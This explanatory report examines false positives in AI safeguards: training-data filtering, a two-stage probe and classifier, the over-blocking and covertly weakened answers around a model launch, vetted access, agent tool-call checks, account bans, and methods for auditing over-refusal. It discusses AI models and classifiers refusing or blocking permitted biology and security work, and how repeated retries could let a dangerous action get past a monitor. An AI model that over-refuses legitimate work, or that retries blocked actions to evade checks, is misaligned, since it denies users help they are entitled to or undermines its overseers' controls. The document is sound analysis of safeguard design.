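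Sometimes the model doesn't need to relearn the skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the missing material when given a passage containing the answer. They suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of such passages. A nursing student could then get a good answer about viruses from a model that was never trained on them, if the company had recognised that she should have access.

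O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of chosen text. Models with this safeguard did badly on the questions even when given the answers. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better against several kinds of attack, but if the removal was a mistake, supplying the missing information would no longer correct it.

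### Keeping the skill in a removable module

Shilov and colleagues tried to make removal both thorough and easy to reverse, by storing the skill in a part of the model that developers can detach. Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, and 64 of its 4,096 other processing units. They then trained the model in three ways, depending on the article:

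- Biology articles changed only the reserved part.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology. A developer who keeps a copy of those weights can put them back without further training. One training run therefore produces both a full version and a reduced one, and the developer could offer the full version to, say, approved medical researchers. Someone who has only the reduced version would need to retrain it on the 92 million tokens of biology text shown in the table.

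The method also works on unlabelled hazardous text. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

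Harmless text can end up in the module as well. If a classifier wrongly labels a medical article as biology, the article trains only the module, and the model loses what it learned from the article when the developer removes the module. After removal, the model's performance on medicine, chemistry and earth science was between that of models trained on weakly and strictly filtered data, so it lost some related knowledge. But that knowledge still exists in the stored module, whereas a filter would have discarded the text.

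The separation made training about 5% less efficient. If that held for larger models, the extra training would be worthwhile for any team that thought it would otherwise have more than about a 5% chance of having to retrain from scratch to recover a skill. But the models were small, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text without testing whether they could do anything dangerous.

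Developers also have to keep a stored module secure, because it contains hazardous knowledge as well as harmless knowledge. Restoring the module brings back all of it at once. A developer who wanted to restore introductory virology but not the rest of biology would have had to decide before training to give virology its own module.

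## Classifiers on deployed models and agents' tool calls

A classifier around a finished model is much easier to correct than a change to the model's weights. If the developers find that the classifier is blocking harmless questions, they can retrain or loosen the classifier without changing the model.

To build Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, developers write a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The developers then generate example conversations from the rules and train the classifier on those conversations.

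The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. If the score gets too high at any point, the system stops the answer. A single mistakenly high score can therefore cut off a harmless answer, and a long answer gives the classifier many chances to make that mistake.

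### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the 2026 system starts with a probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that the main model already computes. The probe adds almost no compute and gives every token a score for how harmful the conversation looks.

During training, the developers average the classifier's scores over 16 tokens, which reduces false positives. Suppose 15 tokens score −2, one scores 8, and anything above 0 counts as harmful. The average is about −1.4, so the single high score doesn't stop the answer.

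The second has to do with labels. Each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless sentences before one turns to weapons, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards "50% harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to e^z, where *z* is its averaged score, so a position that scores 3 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −2. Harmless openings then hardly affect the training, which heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

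When the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

If a student's virology question scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, the final score is −0.7. This is below the threshold of 0, so she gets her answer.

In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the queries it received. This error rate is acceptable for the probe because each mistake uses a little computing time and the user never notices it.

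### What a 0.05% refusal rate measures

The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% Anthropic published for the 2025 system. But Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design with newer components, and that version refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower than the rebuilt version's. Two of their intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, though they needed much more compute to run. The refusal rates also partly reflect how strict the developers decided to be, because they chose the thresholds. For instance, they set the rebuilt system's thresholds so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

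The paper defines this rate as the share of all queries that the system refused, so it also isn't quite a false positive rate. Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries. The two are close if hardly anyone asks about weapons, but if one query in 10,000 were harmful and correctly refused, a fifth of the refusals would be right.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real queries without controlling what users receive. This is a good way to avoid one-sided feedback, because the model still answers the queries that the classifier would have blocked, and a reviewer can read those answers. Over-refusal benchmarks use test prompts, which may not resemble what people ask.

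The average refusal rate over all traffic is a poor measure of the effect on the people refused most often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. If one query in 100 is about biology or chemistry, and all the refusals fall on those queries, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% for those subjects. A person who asks 20 such questions a day would then have a 64% chance of at least one refusal, assuming the errors are independent.

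### Claude Fable 5's wide boundary

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's outputs). A flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

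This "fallback" is a form of action replacement, so the harm from a false positive is the difference between the two answers. That difference may be negligible for a question about a blood test, but for a week-long research project it could be most of the reason for paying for Fable.

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, it wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". Both statements can be true because most sessions have nothing to do with biology, but a biologist would have triggered the classifier constantly.

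Anthropic calls the extra strictness a safety margin. The classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get past it, and Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It argued that the alternative would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months while the classifiers improved. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary block, provided somebody later narrows it.

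The day after launch, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* later described the over-blocking as a running joke and reported that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

Security people were complaining before Fable. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted more than 30 reports in April 2026 about an earlier model's classifier. Users said it had flagged cybersecurity teaching material and work on the structure of biological molecules. It had also sometimes failed to recognise an exemption that Anthropic had approved, when the user reached the model through its API.

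### Answers weakened without notice

One of Fable 5's launch safeguards did not notify users when it acted. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that when the safeguard detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it deliberately made Claude's answers less effective. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, which described the intervention as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

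That is 300 requests in every million, fewer than the 500 that the classifiers in the 2026 paper would refuse. But a user who gets a refusal knows it, and can rephrase the question, complain, or try another model. If she gets a weakened answer instead, she may blame her own prompt or conclude that the model is bad at this kind of work, and if she stops asking, she will never find out otherwise. This is the hot stove effect, except that someone has caused the bad result deliberately.

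Anthropic could still have examined a log of the requests it had flagged, but it couldn't learn from users what they were really doing. Someone whose harmless request had triggered the safeguard had no reason to write in and explain it. Even a long run without complaints would therefore have been almost no evidence that the safeguard was accurate.

The policy lasted about a day. After researchers and developers objected, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, the company told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Some of these false positives would presumably have happened unseen under the old policy too.

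### Withdrawn, restored and narrowed

On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it for all users. The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended everyone's access because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

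The suspension lasted until July 1. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the relaxation of the controls after two weeks of work with the company. People re-examined the evidence for this removal fairly quickly, but it took the attention of a cabinet department. The model returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

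Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 7. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now get help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and clinicians could get help with more of their work.

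The 85% figure counts fallbacks rather than false positives, but it supports a rough estimate of what share of the original filter's diversions were unnecessary. Of every 1,000 biology requests that the launch classifier diverted, the new one would divert about 150. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. If so, nearly all of the other 850 were acceptable by the company's later standard, so at least five in six of the original diversions were unnecessary. The estimate fails if the new classifier misses many more dangerous requests than the old one did, or if the test traffic was unusual.

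Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show why these subjects are hard to separate from dangerous ones, it noted that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards next, on September 1, with a new version of the model. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users can expect these safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, which it previously blocked. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs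 for flaws still go to an Opus model.

The same page describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't necessarily the same thing. Anthropic's safety document for the new version defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". The classifier is intended to block harmless requests inside the safety margin, so that definition excludes them, whereas the definition used here includes any safe request that the filter blocks. Under the company's definition, a team could reduce false positives by widening the intended margin, without letting any more requests through. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and the August update plainly let more through, but comparing such figures requires knowing which definition each one uses.

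Anthropic also published scores that come close to directly measuring how much the filter reduces performance. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with lighter safeguards for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though a weaker model took over most of the diverted tasks. Some of the five-point difference may be chance, and some of the diverted tasks may be of a kind that Anthropic means to block. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* made the same comparison for the next version on a scientific benchmark, and the scores were 75.3% and 74.6%, which is no real difference. Those scores are averages over a whole benchmark, though, and a comparison on a virologist's tasks would look very different.

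Some users may have left in the meantime. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. People who leave stop complaining, so complaints can fall either because a filter improved or because the people it annoyed left.

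As of November 2026, many biology and cybersecurity queries to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus models. Claude Opus 5 also has a filter. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same design, in which a probe checks every request and a second stage checks whatever the probe flags. It reports that cybersecurity queries trigger a fallback less often with Opus 5 than they did with Fable 5.

### Access for vetted users

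A classifier can't always tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one, because they may type the same words. Vetting adds information about the person, which lowers the probability of harm for the vetted group. Under the break-even rule, an action that is too risky to offer to everyone can then be worth allowing for that group.

Anthropic has one such programme for life scientists and another for security professionals. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. To apply, an organisation describes its security work, proves its identity and confirms that it has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest level, Defense Access, and need a paid plan. The highest level involves an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government.

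Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw a grant. It may also turn down an organisation because it can't verify the organisation's work, because of the legal environment where the organisation operates, or because the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These judgements about applicants can be wrong in the same way as judgements about requests. If Anthropic rejects a security teacher because it considers her country risky, it gets no evidence that she would have used the model harmlessly.

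Approval doesn't always end the blocks either. Some people are still blocked after their organisation has a grant, and the programme's help page tells them to check whether an administrator has assigned them access and whether their work falls within their level. The exemptions that failed in April were a similar problem.

OpenAI has a comparable arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The program helps a large laboratory, but a student or small company without such an agreement still gets the standard filter.

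### Auto mode's checks on tool calls

Claude Code's auto mode applies the two-stage design to an agent's actions. The agent can read and search files without being checked by the classifier, and it can also freely edit files in the project folder, where the programmer can review and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which checks them against more than twenty rules about actions such as destroying data, weakening security or sending code to outsiders.

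The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive one couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. But if the agent looks up a job's number and then cancels the job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the number came from the search or the agent made it up. Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

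This classifier's 0.4% false positive rate is fairly precise. The sample had about 10,000 calls, so the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% rate of missed overreach is much less certain because it is based on 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history. According to Anthropic, prompt changes that fixed this did more harm than good.

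Better information can reduce both kinds of mistake. The classifier now checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, and looks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that would discard it. Anthropic points out that the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. A filter that had deleted the upload command could not use this information.

When an action is denied, the agent looks for another route, and Anthropic instructs it not to try to get around the block. If there is nobody to ask, the program ends the session after three denials in a row or twenty in total.

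Customers' reports of using the classifier are encouraging but hard to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many denials were justified. A 0.4% false positive rate alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if the classifier checked about 26 harmless calls in each. One Gusto engineer said that when the classifier stopped him, there was a good reason.

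### Retrying or withdrawing the tool

Suppose an agent makes 200 harmless calls, and each has a 0.4% chance of a false block, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

The expected number is only 0.8, and if each costs one retry, the programmer will hardly notice. Now suppose that the first false block permanently withdraws the tool, and that all the calls need this tool, as they might with the command line. The agent can then expect to complete

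0.996 × (1 − 0.996ⁿ) / 0.004

of its *n* calls.

| Harmless calls needed | Chance of at least one false block | Calls blocked, with retries allowed | Calls lost if the first block withdraws the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 200 | 55% | 0.8 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4 | 756 |

With the same classifier and error rate, withdrawal loses nearly 80 times as many calls over 200 calls and nearly 190 times as many over 1,000. An agent under the withdrawal rule completes only 249 calls on average before it loses the tool, however long it runs. An agent with good substitutes for the tool would lose less.

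The first stage alone would make even the gentler arrangement difficult. It blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so a harmless session of 200 calls would average 17 false blocks, and about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of twenty blocks.

If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly blocking any given three harmless calls in a row would be about one in 16 million. A harmless session that reaches the three-block limit has therefore almost certainly run into the same mistake repeatedly, for example because the settings don't list a repository as belonging to the company. Retrying won't fix that, so a person has to change the settings, and handing control to her after the third block gives her a chance to see why.

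Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the classifier. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, an agent that made the same dangerous attempt three times would get through at least once 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier would tend to give the same verdict on the same command. Still, the risk is a good reason to tell the agent not to work around a block, and to stop it after a few attempts.

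Anthropic decided that a few actions were too risky to retry even with the user's approval. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve these "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to an outside party, and organisations can add their own. The block applies only to the agent in auto mode, so someone who needs such an action can leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Banned accounts

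When a classifier blocks a request, the user can try again and everything else still works. When a developer withdraws a tool or a model, as happened to Fable 5 in June, users lose only that tool or model and can see that it is gone. A ban blocks all of a user's future requests. It also prevents the user from demonstrating harmless behaviour, and they can return only by appealing.

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Anthropic (2026), and the earlier ones come from its reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

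| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

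In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Bans may have become less accurate, or reviewers more lenient, but we can't tell which from the totals. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous period.

The figures also don't show what share of bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the 42,000 overturned bans would be the only mistakes, or about 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But some people with a good case will have given up, missed the email or moved to another company's model. To find out how many, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of unappealed bans.

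Users' reports show how a ban can go wrong, though they give only one side. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a user called alpinisme, who worked at an agricultural technology company, says about 70 people there woke up to emails suspending their accounts. Each email linked to a personal appeal form, so alpinisme first assumed the ban was individual and tried to work out what had caused it, then learned from talking to colleagues that it covered the whole organisation. The company's administrators had received no warning either, and more than a day later nobody had replied to the appeal.

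An OpenAI customer describes a similar case in *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026). The customer suspected a guardrail false positive or a fault in the subscription system, had a case number, and had been waiting several days for an answer. Neither post records how the appeal ended. A mistaken ban on an organisation does so much harm because many people lose access at once, as 70 did in the first case. Those employees could at least compare notes, whereas the customer with a single account had to guess at the cause.

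## Auditing a filter for wrongly blocked actions

To audit a filter, a team looks for safe actions that the filter blocked. The easiest way is to send it harmless requests and count how many it refuses. This requires no user data, but it only covers requests that somebody thought of in advance.

### Suites of harmless requests

Researchers publish over-refusal suites, collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. XSTest, one of the older suites, has 250 harmless prompts written by hand.

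Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on ten public suites in August 2026. Each model answered each prompt once. Two other models judged every reply, which counted as a refusal only if both agreed. These are some of the results for harmless prompts:

| Suite | Prompts | Refused by the model (range over six models) | Refused by Claude Opus 5 | Stopped by Opus 5's classifier |
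|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3–1.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

Models that refused very few prompts in XSTest and OKTest refused 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, so a team that used only the first two suites might wrongly conclude that over-refusal had almost disappeared. Jordan relied on the suites' own labels, so some of the refused prompts may not be entirely harmless.

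Developers can also train models on a public test suite. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to teach models to tell dangerous requests from ones that only look dangerous, and also used XSTest as one of their tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' results on XSTest and on newly generated prompts, and found a weak negative correlation (−0.16). A good XSTest score is therefore little evidence of how a model will treat new requests.

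The last two columns of the table show why it matters which part of the system refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's classifier stopped 17.4% of the prompts and Opus 5 refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused 74% of the refusals. Even if Anthropic trained the model never to refuse a harmless prompt, the classifier would still block that 17.4%. Jordan told the two kinds of refusal apart by the status codes that the companies' systems return with each reply.

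Repeating a refused prompt seldom helped. Jordan repeated each one four times, except those from the harmful suites. Depending on the model, only 2–15% of the repeated prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals. The share rose to 22–34% under the most permissive handling of replies on which the judges disagreed, but even then most refusals were consistent.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

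Many audits count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Jordan found that this method can overcount or undercount refusals. It produced a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational way, it produced a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%.

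The judges made mistakes too. A person who hadn't seen their verdicts checked 100 replies, chosen mostly because they were hard to classify. The judges had called 66 of these full or partial refusals, and the person agreed on 59.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used phrase matching in a study of 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the work was authorised, so every refusal denied help to a legitimate defender. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack.

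The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to raise the refusal rate, which was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned authorisation and 13.7% for the same prompts with those mentions removed. Attackers often make the same claim, so the models may have learned to associate it with attacks.

Three of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand. The program had classified 50% of these as refusals, but only 35% were refusals according to the majority human label. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their refusal rates as upper bounds.

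That conclusion may be wrong for the overall rate. The program would have labeled about 12% of a simple random sample as refusals, not 50%, so the check presumably included extra refusals. The program and the people agreed on 160 of the 200 replies, so 35 of the 100 replies that the program labeled as refusals weren't refusals, and it missed 5 refusals among the other 100.

If those error rates hold for the whole study, about 189 of the 291 replies the program counted as refusals actually were, and it missed about 105 more among the other 2,099 replies. That makes 294 in total, almost the same as the original count. The estimate depends heavily on the five missed refusals, and uncertainty about them alone means the true rate could be between about 10% and 18%. The errors may not cancel within a single category, so the 43.8% figure is less reliable than the overall rate.

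### A low refusal rate isn't enough

A model can also reduce its refusals by answering dangerous requests. Lu and colleagues found that as they trained models to refuse dangerous prompts, the models also refused more harmless-looking ones. *SSP-Bench* shows a similar pattern across finished models, with a correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

An audit therefore also needs requests that the model *should* refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology prompts, includes 15 of these and runs each one five times on every model. A well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the time. If a new version of a filter refuses fewer harmless prompts and still passes this check, it has probably become more accurate, not just more lenient. However, 15 prompts can't cover many kinds of danger.

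Prompt suites also reveal little about agents. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out that XSTest and OR-Bench don't measure whether an agent uses a tool it is authorised to use, or what happens when it does. A model might explain how to stop a frozen program while its filter blocks the command to do so.

### Reviewing a random sample of blocks

A team can learn about the requests people really make by reviewing what the filter blocked. Suppose it blocked 50,000 actions last month. Reviewers examine 400 chosen at random and judge 60 of them harmless. The estimated share of mistakes is 60/400 = 15%, with a 95% margin of error of

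1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 3.5 percentage points.

That makes about 7,500 wrongful blocks, probably between 5,750 and 9,250. Halving the margin would take 1,600 reviews. The margin hardly depends on the total number of blocks, so 400 reviews would be about as informative for five million blocks as for 50,000.

The 15% is the share of blocks that are mistakes, not the false positive rate. If the filter had checked ten million safe actions, 7,500 wrongful blocks would be a false positive rate of 0.075%.

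A simple random sample can miss a bad rule that seldom applies. If a rule made 1,000 of the 50,000 blocks, only about eight of them would be in the sample. The team can instead stratify the sample, which means choosing a separate random sample for each rule:

| Rule | Blocks | Reviewed | Judged harmless | Blocks each review represents | Estimated wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible leaked secrets | 40,000 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
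| Uploads | 9,000 | 100 | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| Stopping programs | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 800 |

The fifth column is the weight, equal to one divided by the probability that reviewers picked the block. Of the 400 blocks reviewed, 130 stopped harmless actions, so the unweighted estimate of the share of mistaken blocks would be 32.5%. The weighted estimate is again 7,500 mistaken blocks, or 15% of all blocks. The overall margin of error is slightly wider, at 3.7 percentage points, but the team now knows that about 80% of the blocks under the third rule are wrong.

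Reviewers' mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If reviewers recognise every harmless action but also judge 5% of dangerous ones harmless, the audit will report that 15% of blocks were mistakes when the true figure is 10.5%. Two reviewers should judge some of the blocks independently, without seeing the filter's reason, which might sway them.

### Choosing how many blocks to review

The apple tasting research described earlier also produced a sampling algorithm called STAP, which adjusts the number of checks based on the mistakes found so far. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses it to label text with less work from experts. The program labels words with a simple rule of thumb and consults an expert only when it predicts that the expert would disagree with the rule. Wrong predictions of agreement would go unnoticed, so the program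 uses STAP to send the expert some of the cases where it predicts agreement.

To use STAP on a filter, a team could review each new block with probability

√((m + 1) / t),

where *t* is the number of blocks reviewed so far and *m* is the number that turned out to be mistakes. After 100 reviews without a mistake, the probability is 10%, and after 10,000 it is 1%. If 15 of the first 100 were mistakes, it is 40%. Brantley and colleagues count *t* and *m* separately for each label that the rule of thumb suggests. A team could do the same for each of its filter's rules, so a long clean record for one wouldn't reduce the checks on another.

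STAP was designed for a learner that corrects itself. If nobody fixes the rule and 15% of its blocks are still wrong, the review probability stays near √0.15, or 39%, which would mean about 19,000 reviews for 50,000 blocks. The team should then fix the rule instead of continuing to measure it. Grant and Leslie note that the mathematical guarantees for STAP and related methods weaken as the number of distinct cases grows, so they are of no use when every case can be different.

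### Letting some blocked actions through

Reviewers can only judge whether a blocked action looks harmless. To find out what it would have done, somebody has to let it happen.

The payments company Stripe has audited its card fraud filter by allowing some of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that gives each payment a risk score and blocks those above 50. In the simplest version of the audit, the system allows a random 5% of those payments and checks whether the cardholders dispute them. Disputes can take weeks to arrive, so Manapat waited about 60 days before using the results.

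Manapat used made-up figures in his example. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the system lets 5,000 of these through, or one in 20. If 1,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be legitimate, each represents 20 payments, so the model would have wrongly blocked about 20,000. The other 890,000 legitimate payments score below 50. The false positive rate is therefore 20,000/910,000, or 2.2%.

A better version reduces fraud losses by letting through more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with a score near 100. Each released payment is then weighted by the number of payments it represents, which is 5 if its probability of release was 20% and 10,000 if it was 0.01%. However, Stripe's estimates jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day period they covered. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for the fraud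 that these releases let through.

The same released payments can be used to test any number of new models or thresholds. They also help keep the filter good at catching fraud. According to the abstract of another Stripe talk, on the PyData conference website, a model trained only on payments that weren't blocked would have too few examples of fraud and would "forget" how to detect it.

Lenders have done something similar. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German company that made 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted through Kreditech's usual process, which rejected 31% of applicants. If that process would also have rejected 31% of the unscored borrowers, those borrowers defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the rest of the group.

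The scoring was therefore useful, but most rejected applicants may still have been people who would have repaid. If 10% of accepted borrowers default, for instance, about 32% of rejected applicants would have defaulted and 68% would have repaid. Under the break-even rule, Kreditech might still be right to reject all the rejected applicants.

A team with only a small released sample should probably use it first to evaluate the filter. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tried to correct both the training and the evaluation of credit models for missing data on rejected applicants. They concluded that correcting the evaluation was much more promising.

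### When not to release anything

Random release, like any live trial of a removed action, is reasonable only when the harm would be small, visible and repairable. A disputed payment meets this standard because it costs a known amount and the company can refund it. Releasing even a small sample of commands that could wipe a customer's database would not be reasonable. A team also shouldn't run the experiment if it could harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

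Attackers can also exploit random releases. If the filter releases 5% of blocks and draws again at every attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Manapat recommends making one decision for a whole payment session, because repeated attempts by the same person aren't independent and would distort the statistics. A single draw for each task would also stop an agent from getting a blocked command through by repeating it.

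Sometimes a team can observe the outcome of a blocked action without releasing it. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit reports to see how rejected loan applicants handled other debts. This was often possible because more than 90% of all applicants had at least one loan product on their report. Similarly, if a filter blocks an agent's upload and the programmer then does it by hand, the team can check whether it caused any harm. Programmers will mostly do this for uploads they feel sure about, so the results will probably make blocked uploads look safer than they were.

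### Switching off one rule at a time

To estimate how much useful work a rule blocks, a team can give the agent a set of tasks in a disposable copy of its environment, then repeat them with only that rule switched off. The difference in completed tasks provides this estimate, which a count of wrongly blocked actions does not. The copy should contain fake secrets and fake customers so that the team can also count the harmful actions the rule would have prevented.

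Here are invented results for the three rules in the earlier table:

| Rules switched off | Tasks completed out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 350 |
| Possible leaked secrets | 352 |
| Uploads | 350 |
| Stopping programs | 390 |
| Possible leaked secrets and uploads | 410 |

The rule against stopping programs wrongly blocks the fewest actions but prevents the most tasks by itself, perhaps because the agent has no other way to deal with a frozen program. The rule about leaked secrets wrongly blocks five times as many actions, yet switching it off lets the agent complete only two more tasks. If the two runs used different tasks, a difference of less than about 27 tasks could easily be due to chance. Using the same tasks in both runs usually makes smaller differences detectable.

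The last row shows a weakness of testing rules one at a time. Many uploads contain something that looks like a password, so both rules block them. Switching off either rule alone allows almost no extra tasks, but switching off both allows 60 more. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs, so a team would start with the pairs that most often block the same action.

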